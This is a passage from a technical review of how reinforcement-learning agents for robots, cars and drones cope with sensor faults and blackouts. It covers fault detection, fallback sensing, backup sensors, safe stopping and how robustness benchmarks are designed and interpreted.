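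A designer who expects blackouts can include them in training without removing much data. Suppose all the sensors share one link that fails with probability 0.002 per step and, once down, recovers with probability 0.05 per step. The link then works 96% of the time, and a 1,000-step episode contains about two blackouts, lasting 20 steps on average. Removing half the observations independently would remove far more data but almost never produce a 20-step gap.

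## Noticing that a sensor has failed, and falling back on others

Many of the methods described so far rely on a flag that marks each missing reading. Without a flag, the agent treats a faulty sensor's false readings as true when it updates its memory or belief.

### One false reading

The corridor robot from the first section shows how much harm this can do. It starts in cell 0 and commands three moves to the right, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. If its position sensor goes silent, its best estimate of its position is 2.4, with an average squared error of 0.48. If the sensor instead freezes at "cell 0" and the robot treats each reading as certain, it concludes that all three moves failed. The average squared error is then 6.24, 13 times as large. After ten commands, the error is 1.6 with the silent sensor and 65.6 with the frozen one.

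Suppose the robot is looking for a door at cell 2. Without readings, it can stop after two commands and be at the door 64% of the time, but with the frozen sensor it drives past the door and keeps going. A working door detector can't correct the mistake, because the robot assigns cell 2 a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

The robot can avoid this trap by treating the sensor's condition as part of the hidden state. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability that the sensor froze before the first move. Three readings of "cell 0" are certain if the sensor is frozen and have a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008, if it works. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault rises to 56% after three such readings and to 97% after five. The robot has to check the whole sequence because one move in five fails even when the sensor works, so no single reading looks suspicious.

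### Rejecting readings that fit badly

An agent with a world model already has a prediction to check its readings against. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses this prediction to find faulty sensors in DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's corrected distribution q and its predicted distribution p over its internal states z:

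surprise = Σ q(z) ln[q(z)/p(z)], summed over all z.

The surprise is zero if the observation doesn't change the model's probabilities. If the model gave two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the observation reverses them, the surprise is 1.76.

An agent with several sensors looks for a set of them that gives low surprise:

1. It calculates the surprise from each sensor alone.
2. It switches off the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time.
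3. It acts on the state estimate with the lowest surprise of all those it has calculated.

With seven sensors, this shortcut takes 14 calculations, while trying every possible set would take 127. It usually scored about as well as the full search.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots avoid hazards using three camera views. They corrupted the sensors without telling the agent. When up to five driving sensors failed, the agent generally kept more of its score than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent or one trained with Peri and colleagues' masks. However, at least one sensor always worked, and some of the sensors were overhead maps of the road and traffic, so a single intact sensor could provide most of the information needed to drive. Repeating old frames lowered the scores on all three driving tasks.

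Choosing the lowest surprise also has a weakness in principle, because it favours sensors that add little information. In an exact belief update, a missing observation leaves the prediction unchanged, so its surprise is zero. The rule can also favour a frozen camera when the model expects the scene to stay the same.

An agent with only one camera can't switch to another sensor. It rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, then acts on its own predictions until an image passes. The experiments also included two other rejection tests, one based on surprise and one on a separate image classifier. The table gives average scores on a four-lane driving task with 75% of images corrupted.

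| Corruption | Surprise | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 242 | 572 |
| Blocked regions | 276 | 484 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |
| Brightness shifts | 72 | −466 |

The classifier, trained on examples of random noise, handled that fault and blocked regions well but failed on the other three. Detecting faults by surprise requires no examples of them and kept the average score positive in every row, although the reported spread was larger than the average each time.

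The reconstruction test can't detect a frozen camera, because it reconstructs each image without using the history. A sharp image from ten seconds ago passes as easily as a current one. The single-camera driving tests included no frozen images.

### Real events are surprising too

A camera image of a child running into the road may differ from the model's prediction as much as an image spoiled by glare does. If the agent rejects the image of the child, it discards the reading it most needs. Suppose a sensor fault occurs on one step in 1,000, a real event that the model did not predict occurs on two in 1,000, and the agent rejects the reading in both cases. Two out of three rejections then discard an accurate reading.

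A second sensor can help distinguish a sensor fault from a real but unexpected event, since a real child should show up on both a camera and a laser scanner. But an agent that relies on the sensors whose readings best match its prediction may still get this wrong. If the camera and scanner both detect a child but a stored road map doesn't show one, the map matches the prediction best, so the agent may ignore the camera and scanner.

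*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* gives no false-alarm rate. If reconstruction errors followed a normal distribution, only one normal image in 3.5 million would exceed the average by five standard deviations. With another distribution, the share could be higher, but no more than 4%.

In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms on a simulated four-legged robot with a depth camera. One network estimates terrain features from the camera images, along with the uncertainty of those estimates. A second network, the gate, controls whether the walking policy can use these features. The researchers trained the gate on images that they had corrupted and labelled.

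| Images | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fault types used in training | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| New fault types (stripes and reflections) | 0.3% | 24.0% |
| Clean images during jumps and climbs | 0.4% | – |

The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means about 12 wrong rejections per minute. The gate missed new types of fault nearly eight times as often as familiar ones. The clean images came from the kinds of terrain used in training, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for an unfamiliar obstacle.

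Uncertainty alone would be an unreliable sign of sensor failure. When the robot jumped over a gap, its uncertainty rose sharply in mid-air because the edge of the gap had left the camera's view, even though the camera was working properly. The gate uses uncertainty as one of several inputs and learned to stay open in such cases.

### Falling back on joint sensing

A walking robot that rejects its camera images can still sense the ground through its legs. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to combine a height map of the ground, built from camera or laser-scanner data, with measurements of its joint positions and body movement.

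A teacher policy first learned with PPO in simulation, with perfect information about the terrain. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher and reconstruct the true terrain from imperfect readings. The simulated map had ordinary errors 60% of the time, large offsets 30% of the time, and noise strong enough to hide the terrain completely 10% of the time.

The student's belief encoder is a recurrent network that turns the map features l, the joint readings and its memory into a summary b′. It then calculates the final belief state as

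b = g(b′) + α l,

where g is another network and α is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, also calculated from b′. Each number sets how much of one map feature passes directly into the belief. When α is near 0, the encoder blocks this direct path.

The robot receives no signal that the map is wrong, so it has to detect errors through contact with its feet. When it stepped on a foam block that looked solid, it lowered its estimate of the ground's height and kept the correction after the foot left the block. It treated a transparent block as flat ground until it hit the block. At a cliff, contact comes too late to prevent a fall. Miki and colleagues warn that the robot may step off one because it assumes that the ground continues where the map has no data.

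They also covered the cameras completely and sent the robot over two stairs. It bumped into the first stair, adjusted its steps and climbed up. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. Walking without vision does limit performance, however. An earlier controller that used only joint and body sensing reached 0.6 metres per second, half the new controller's speed, and began to fail at 20-centimetre steps. With vision, the new controller reliably climbed 30.5-centimetre steps.

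The gate itself helped most when the map was accurate. On standard stairs, it brought the student's actions 11% closer to the teacher's with small map errors, but only 4% closer with large ones.

Later designs differ on whether to blend vision and joint sensing or switch between them. *VB-Com* (2025) gives a humanoid robot one policy that uses vision and one that doesn't, and switches to the second when poor vision disrupts its walking. *CAP* (2026) keeps both sources active, and argues that switching treats a partly corrupted image as worthless. *KiVi* (2025) processes vision and joint sensing separately. With its camera fully covered, the robot walked cautiously but steadily, while a version without this separation sometimes pitched abruptly.

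Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose a switch because their policy had trained only with map features that were either fully present or zero. To prevent rapid switching, the gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8. In simulated tests with corrupted images on five types of ordinary terrain, their robot succeeded in an average of 99% of attempts, compared with 85% without the gate. A version whose teacher had never practised walking blind always failed, so most of the robustness therefore came from learning to walk without vision.

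Their tests on a real robot support the point that a false reading can be worse than a missing one. When they replaced every depth image with zeros, the robot succeeded in all five trials at each speed, even on stairs at 1 metre per second. When they blurred each image over time, it succeeded on stairs in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1. The gate may have accepted the blurred images as usable. The robots kept their joint sensors in all these tests, so none of the tests included a blackout.

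### Filling in for a lost camera from old demonstrations

A robot arm that loses a camera can sometimes find a suitable action in recordings of earlier successes. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) describes a system built around a library of expert demonstrations. The arm has one camera viewing the scene, another on its hand, and a written instruction.

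If a camera is missing, the system looks for demonstrations that match the remaining inputs and combines their stored image features to replace those from the missing camera. A policy trained with PPO ranks these demonstrations by how useful they are likely to be. The system then uses the completed observation to select recorded actions, which the arm replays without further feedback.

The table gives success rates in per cent on three groups of ten simulated tasks. The earlier methods are five imitation learners, including one trained with missing cameras and one designed to rely less on any single camera.

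| Tasks | Missing camera | Best earlier method | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Scene | 8 | 70 |
| Goal | Hand | 20 | 71 |
| Object | Scene | 30 | 73 |
| Object | Hand | 23 | 68 |
| Spatial | Scene | 14 | 54 |
| Spatial | Hand | 11 | 44 |

Ismkhan and Bouchahcia call this "complete camera dropout", but one of the two cameras always worked. Earlier methods did badly in their tests after losing one camera, and the tests didn't cover the loss of both.

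The written instruction was also still available. With only ten tasks in each group, it may have been enough to find a demonstration of the right task, with the cameras helping only to choose among the 50 recordings of it. A test with neither camera would show how much the instruction contributes. The paper also gives no success rate for retrieval with both cameras, so the effect of losing one is unknown. Because the arm replays its actions without feedback, it can't respond if an object slips.

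### Choosing backup sensors

A designer can also install backup sensors, but usually can't afford one for every sensor. Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, look for the set of backups that gives a trained policy the highest expected return within a budget. In their model, sensor i fails at the start of an episode with probability dᵢ and reports zeros until the episode ends. With a backup, the agent loses the reading only if both copies fail, which has probability dᵢ².

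Testing every combination of failures would take too long, so they run the policy with each sensor, and each pair of sensors, switched off. From these returns they estimate the benefit of a set of backups as

Σ xᵢΔᵢ + Σ xᵢxⱼΔᵢⱼ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the designer buys a backup for sensor i and 0 otherwise. Δᵢ is the gain from that backup alone, and Δᵢⱼ corrects for pairs. If two sensors can replace each other, for example, backing up both adds little, so Δᵢⱼ is negative. A search algorithm then looks for the best set, with a penalty for exceeding the budget.

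They tested this on nine tasks, with ten random combinations of costs, budgets and failure probabilities for each. The table shows average returns for three of the robots.

| Robot | No backups | Chosen backups | A backup for every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,979 | 2,674 | 3,221 |
| Walker | 2,402 | 3,388 | 4,097 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,119 | 9,643 | 10,711 |

The chosen backups achieved 56% to 59% of the gain from duplicating everything, which would have exceeded the budget. In the four tasks small enough to check every set of backups, including the hopper, the method found the best set.

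The estimate ignores episodes in which three or more sensors fail, including those in which all of them fail. With 11 sensors that each fail 10% of the time, this leaves out 9% of episodes. If each fails 20% of the time, it leaves out 38%.

The formula dᵢ² also holds only if the two copies fail independently. In that case, if each fails in 10% of episodes, both fail in 1%. If they instead share a cable that fails in 2% of episodes, and each copy's total failure rate is still 10%, both are down in about 2.7% of episodes. A separate cable may then be a better purchase than another sensor.

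A backup also helps only if the agent knows which copy to use. If one sensor sends plausible false values, the agent can't tell which of two disagreeing copies is right. With three copies, it can take a majority vote, which fails only if at least two are faulty. If each copy fails independently 10% of the time, at least two of three fail 2.8% of the time. With two copies whose failures are always detected, the agent loses both 1% of the time.

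### Stopping safely

When no other sensor can take over, the agent may have to stop. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* suggests pulling over in response to rejected images, but doesn't test it. To pull over, a car must still be able to locate the edge of the road.

Detection time matters as well. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres if it takes half a second to notice the fault. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres. If the car's last good image showed 50 metres of clear road, it can stop in time, provided nothing enters the road meanwhile. At 25 metres per second, it would need about 65 metres, so it would have to drive more slowly to be able to stop safely.

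A robot that stopped at each of the 12 false alarms per minute in *PROOF* would hardly get anywhere, while one that briefly switched to joint sensing would lose little. Waiting for five alarms in a row before stopping would take only a tenth of a second, but it would help less if false alarms tend to come in groups.

A walking robot in mid-step, like the hopper in mid-jump, can't stop immediately, so it needs its joint and balance sensors until it has stopped. Backups for these sensors may matter more than a second camera, even if the camera contributes more to the robot's usual speed.

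A drone in flight has no safe resting position. If it loses its satellite position but its motion sensors still work, it can stay roughly level and descend. With a constant tilt error of 0.05 radians, it would drift about 1 metre sideways in two seconds and 6 metres in five, ignoring air resistance. If it also loses the sensors that measure its tilt and rotation, it can't reliably stay level, and switching off the motors makes it fall. Its designer has to prepare for that failure before take-off, for instance by adding a parachute or motion sensors with their own power supply.

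## How robustness is tested, and what the tests show about long blackouts

An agent's score under sensor dropout depends partly on how researchers remove its readings. An agent can pass a test that withholds a fifth of its readings but fail one that withholds far fewer, if the missing readings are consecutive.

### What a test has to specify

To make a result interpretable, researchers need to settle and report seven things:

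1. which readings go missing, and whether they go missing together
2. the share of readings that go missing
3. how long each outage lasts
4. when in the task an outage begins
5. whether the agent receives a missing-data flag
6. whether the agent trained with the same kind of failure
7. how they measure success.

Researchers can start outages at random moments to measure the average drop in performance, or at chosen moments to look for the largest drop. In either case, it helps to run each episode with and without the outage, using the same starting state and random disturbances. Otherwise, a few unlucky starts can look like an effect of the missing readings.

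The most common measure is the share of normal performance that the agent keeps. Noronha and Liang calculate it as a relative change,

(P(gaps) − P(full)) / P(full),

where P is the success rate or the return. This number can mislead if the agent performs badly with full observations. On their plate-sliding task at 80% availability, for example, it makes the memoryless agent look slightly more robust than the state-space one, which succeeded almost twice as often.

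The relative change can even be positive. In *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025), researchers permanently removed one type of reading from a simulated humanoid, in both training and testing. Without the mass and inertia readings, their agent did better than a standard agent that received everything. The researchers credit their encoder with reconstructing the missing information from the other readings. Reconstruction could explain an equal score but not a higher one, since removing information can't raise the best attainable return. The standard agent must have made poor use of the readings it had.

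Average returns and success rates also hide rare disasters, which is why Stahlhofen and colleagues reported the worst case. Another useful measure is how long an agent takes to recover after its sensors return. This would distinguish a robot that stumbles briefly from one that wanders off and takes a minute to find its way back.

### How an average can hide a long blackout

The unstable control problem from earlier, with a = 1.2, shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose the controller's command can't exceed 1.5 in either direction. If the quantity x reaches 7.5, the strongest command can only hold it there, because 1.2 × 7.5 − 1.5 = 7.5. Beyond that point, x grows whatever the controller does.

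Suppose also that x is 0 when the sensors fail, the disturbances are normally distributed, and no further disturbances matter once the sensors return. The chance that x is still within the recoverable range is then as follows.

| Blind steps | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 20 | 10% |

Dropping 20% of readings independently produces about 160 gaps in a 1,000-step episode. Of these, 96% last one or two steps, and this controller completes about 98% of episodes. On the shared link described earlier, which loses only 4% of readings but in blackouts that average 20 steps, the same controller completes about a third of episodes.

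The average chance of recovering from a gap is

Σ P(k) S(k), summed over gap lengths k,

where P(k) is the share of gaps that last k steps and S(k) is the chance of recovering from one of them. A test with random losses measures only the sum, and its P(k) is practically zero for long gaps. If researchers measured S(k) instead, by imposing blackouts of fixed lengths, an engineer could estimate the average for any link by inserting that link's own outage lengths.

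Imposing long blackouts also takes much less testing than waiting for them to occur by chance, because independent losses almost never produce them. Even so, researchers need many trials at each blackout length. An agent that survives all 100 blackouts in a test could still have a true failure rate of 3%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of surviving them all.

### The Real-World RL Suite

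*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* introduced the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated tasks in which researchers can set the probability and length of sensor faults. The four tasks tested were swinging up a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The paper trained two algorithms from 2018, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds. Neither algorithm was designed to cope with missing readings, so current agents may well do better.

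The paper reports returns with faulty sensors only as plots. Mild freezing did less harm than mild dropout, even though the agent lost the same information. This is probably because a value frozen for a few steps is still close to the true one, while the default value that replaces a dropped reading can be far from it.

The suite has three preset levels of difficulty. The values in the last column hold if a working sensor can fail at any step with the stated probability.

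| Level | Probability of a fault | Length in steps | Implied availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.01 | 1 | 99% |
| Medium | 0.05 | 5 | 80% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 10 | 50% |

When sensor faults were the only problem, performance stayed close to normal at the easy level, but D4PG struggled at the hard level. Because the probability and length of the faults rise together, comparing the levels can't separate their effects. The suite's combined benchmark adds delays, noise and other problems to the sensor faults. D4PG's return on the walker fell from 983 with none of these problems to 514, 75 and 60 at the three levels, but the sensor faults may account for only a small part of the drop.

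These settings also produce few blackouts. If the five readings of the pole and cart fail independently at the hard level, all five are missing at one step in 32, and each blackout lasts about two and a half steps. The humanoid has 67 readings, so it would practically never lose them all. The paper's scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, so the agents were always scored on the same kind of failures they had trained with.

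Another of the suite's tests comes closer to a blackout, although its purpose was to study slow computers. The agent chose an action from a fresh observation and then had to repeat it for a fixed number of steps. This is equivalent to regular short blackouts during which the agent holds its last action. Returns generally fell as the number of repeats grew. The four-legged robot tolerated repetition better than the walker or the pole and cart, despite having more readings and motors. The paper's explanation is that it is the most stable of the four robots, which fits the earlier calculations of how quickly errors grow during a blackout.

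### Tests of recall

Other benchmarks test whether an agent can remember. POPGym, a collection of partially observable tasks from 2023, includes a game in which the agent must name a card it saw several steps earlier. Wang, He and Jin's one-bit test, described earlier, is similar.

Like the bit, the card doesn't change while the agent remembers it, so a good score doesn't show that the agent could keep track of a moving robot during a blackout.

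Some comparisons of memory networks use robots. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues criticise one, RLBenchNet (2025), because it creates partial observability by permanently removing velocities or shrinking the agent's field of view. Neither method involves the temporary loss of a sensor reading.

### A neural driver and a short program

A racing test shows how quickly an agent can fail when it has never trained with missing readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive in the TORCS simulator, then searched for a short, readable program that imitates it. They ran each candidate program on the track, recorded what the network would have done in the same situations, and looked for a similar program that matched those actions more closely. They stopped when the reward no longer improved.

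The cars had 29 sensors, but one program for the accelerator used only two, which measure engine speed e and the car's distance from the middle of the track. Its command was

3.97(c − e) + 0.01 Σ(c − e) + 48.79(e_previous − e),

where the sum covers the last five readings. The target speed c is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle and 0.40 elsewhere.

Verma and colleagues then blocked these two sensors at random. They chose these two because the programs depend on them, so the choice did not favour the programs. The table gives the distance in metres that each driver travelled before crashing.

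| Track | Probability of blocking | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 | 1,976 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 | 200 |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 | 1,477 |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 | 287 |

The neural driver crashed almost immediately, even though its 27 other sensors still worked. Redundant sensors are evidently little use to a policy that has never had to substitute one for another.

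The program's advantage may come from its cautious driving. On CG-Speedway-1, its steering commands varied less than a quarter as much as the neural driver's, and it took 62 seconds per lap to the neural driver's 54. A smoother policy changes its actions less when a reading disappears, as in the bound by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues, and a slower car covers less ground before the next reading arrives. The test doesn't separate these effects from the effect of using a program instead of a neural network, so a network trained to steer gently might have done as well.

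The program also performed badly when readings became scarce. Raising the probability of blocking from 50% to 90% cut the distance it covered by 90% on one track and 81% on the other.

### Losing sight of a landing pad

A drone that lands by camera can lose sight of its target. Noronha and Liang cite Aikins, Jagtap and Nguyen (2024), whose LSTM policy for landing a drone on a moving platform outperformed both a memoryless policy and a conventional filtering controller when observations were noisy or missing.

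*Prompt Re-Specification and Target-Mask Availability in Mask-Conditioned Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui and Kim, 2026) tests whether missing sightings of a landing pad do more harm than inaccurate ones. In the simulations, an image-recognition model finds the pad in each camera image and passes its outline to the policy. Tsui and Kim took a policy trained only on perfect outlines, gave it the recognition model's outlines, and then repaired one type of error at a time.

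| Outlines given to the policy | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 82.5% |
| From the recognition model | 1.5% |
| From the model, with missing outlines filled in | 87.0% |

In a smaller test, correcting the position and size of the outlines that did arrive produced no successful landings in 50 attempts. The gaps therefore caused nearly all of the failures. (The advantage of repaired outlines over perfect ones is small enough to be chance.)

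Tsui and Kim trained their main policy with the gaps in the recognition model's detections. They also gave it flags, the time since the last detection, and estimates from a tracker that follows the pad between detections. The policy landed in 75.6% of episodes. When they replaced the pad with a banana-themed one, the share of images with no outline rose from 15% to 41%, and the success rate fell to 12.0%. Changing the recognition model's text description of the pad raised the success rate to 68.4% without retraining the policy.

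These figures count missing images regardless of how they are grouped, so one four-second loss counts the same as many brief ones. With the new pad, the drone crashed in 45 of its 220 failures, and in the other 175 it was still in the air when the 30-second limit expired. A success rate counts both outcomes as failures, although they are very different for a real drone.

Filling gaps with a tracker can produce false outlines. When Tsui and Kim restarted the tracker at every detection, it supplied an outline more often, but it also produced more outlines after the pad had left the image. The landing rate did not reliably improve.

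### Changing only the length of the blackout

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes a test that can measure S(k). A robot defends its goal in air hockey and loses its tracking for up to 400 milliseconds. The researchers used the same 225 shots at each of five blackout lengths, so only the length of the blackout changed. They compared a policy that has a world model and recurrent memory with the best of three memoryless PPO policies they trained. The table gives the percentage of shots saved.

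| Policy | No blackout | 400 ms blackout |
|---|---|---|
| World model with memory | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| Memoryless | 90.7 | 33.3 |

These results allow a rare estimate of the unavoidable loss, which is at most about 3 percentage points, because one policy still saved 96.9% of shots during the longest blackout. The memoryless policy lost much more, and almost all of that loss was avoidable.

The two policies differ in their training as well as their memory, so the researchers also erased the world-model policy's memory at the start of each blackout. In 400-millisecond blackouts, this cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%. The policy therefore relied heavily on what it had stored before the blackout. The drop may overstate this reliance somewhat, because suddenly resetting the memory mid-shot could also disrupt the network.

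The task suits prediction well because the puck slides along a nearly regular path. An error of 0.1 metres per second in its estimated speed puts its position off by only 4 centimetres after 400 milliseconds. The simulated hopper's balance errors would grow much faster over the same period, which is 50 of its steps. The test also ends before the better policy breaks down, so that policy's limit is beyond 400 milliseconds but otherwise unknown.

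### The main experiments compared

The next table covers the other main experiments. For independent losses, the typical outage is the average that follows from the dropout rate.

| Experiment | Task | What went missing | Typical outage | Did the agent receive a flag? | Longer outages than in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and Stone | Atari games | Whole screen, independently | 2 frames | No | Only for agents trained without gaps |
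| Igl and colleagues | Atari games | Whole screen, independently | 2 frames | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulated running robots | All readings, independently | 2–10 steps | Yes | In one demonstration |
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | Simulated running robots | Single readings and groups, by Markov chains | 1.1 steps | Yes | No |
| Becker and Neumann | Simulated control tasks | Images | 3–7 frames | Yes | No |
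| Noronha and Liang | Simulated robot arms | All readings, independently | 1–2 steps | No | No |
| Freeman and colleagues | Swinging up a pole | All readings, independently | 10–20 steps | No | No |
| Ordonez and colleagues | Fixed mazes | All readings, in dark cells | Up to 40 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Simulated robot arms | All observations, at random | Up to about 40 actions | Yes | Yes |
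| Peri and colleagues | Two-legged robot | Up to four joint sensors | Whole trial | Yes | Yes |
| Rodrigues and Azevedo | Traffic lights | Some detectors, by a Markov chain or for a fixed period | 20–720 steps | No | No |
| Stahlhofen and colleagues | Simulated running robots | One reading | Whole episode | Yes | No |
| Verma and colleagues | Simulated racing | Two of 29 sensors | 2–10 steps | An empty reading | Yes |
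| *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* | Simulated robots | Single readings | 1–10 steps at the preset levels | No | No |

During the longest outages in the table, for the traffic lights and the two-legged robot, most sensors kept working. These results show that agents can rely on their remaining sensors for a long time, which is a different skill from acting without any.

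Only three experiments, by Ordonez and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, removed every reading for ten steps or more and also tested longer gaps than those in training. In all three, an agent could succeed with a memorised or repeated sequence of actions, without tracking how random disturbances had changed its situation.

The pole in Freeman and colleagues' tests is harder to control because it falls if the agent does nothing. But their agents were tested at the same dropout rates they had trained with, and the scores combine results from gaps of all lengths.

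None of these experiments measures how a walking or flying robot's chance of recovery falls with the length of a total sensor blackout, and none compares a recurrent policy with an explicit state estimate over the same increasingly long blackouts. A direct test would train both on gaps of up to, say, ten steps, then impose blackouts of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps from the same starting states.

### How agents fail

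A blind agent can fail long after the error that causes the failure. For example, Peri and colleagues' simulated two-legged robot fell only after about 250 steps with predicted joint readings, so it would have passed a test that ended after 100 steps.

Some agents get stuck instead. Ordonez and colleagues' agents sometimes repeated their last action during blackouts, and Tsui and Kim's drones mostly ran out of time. An agent that holds still or repeats itself may look safe in a short blackout but may never finish the task in a long one.

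Failures can also occur when the sensors return. A controller that responds to changes may react to the first new reading as if the measured quantity had suddenly changed. In the racing program above, if an empty reading counts as 0, an engine speed that returns at 0.44 looks like a sudden jump. The last term of the formula then lowers the accelerator command by about 21 for one step, far more than the other two terms can offset.

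Overconfidence is more dangerous, because it can prolong the blackout. In the unstable example with a = 1.2, the true standard deviation of the error after ten blind steps is 9.2. Suppose an agent still estimates this standard deviation as 1 and, to guard against faulty sensors, rejects any reading more than five estimated standard deviations from its prediction. It will then reject the first correct reading 59% of the time. If it keeps relying on its own prediction, the error grows by another 20% at each step, so the next correct reading is even more likely to be rejected. Researchers have to keep the test running well after the sensors come back to detect this failure.
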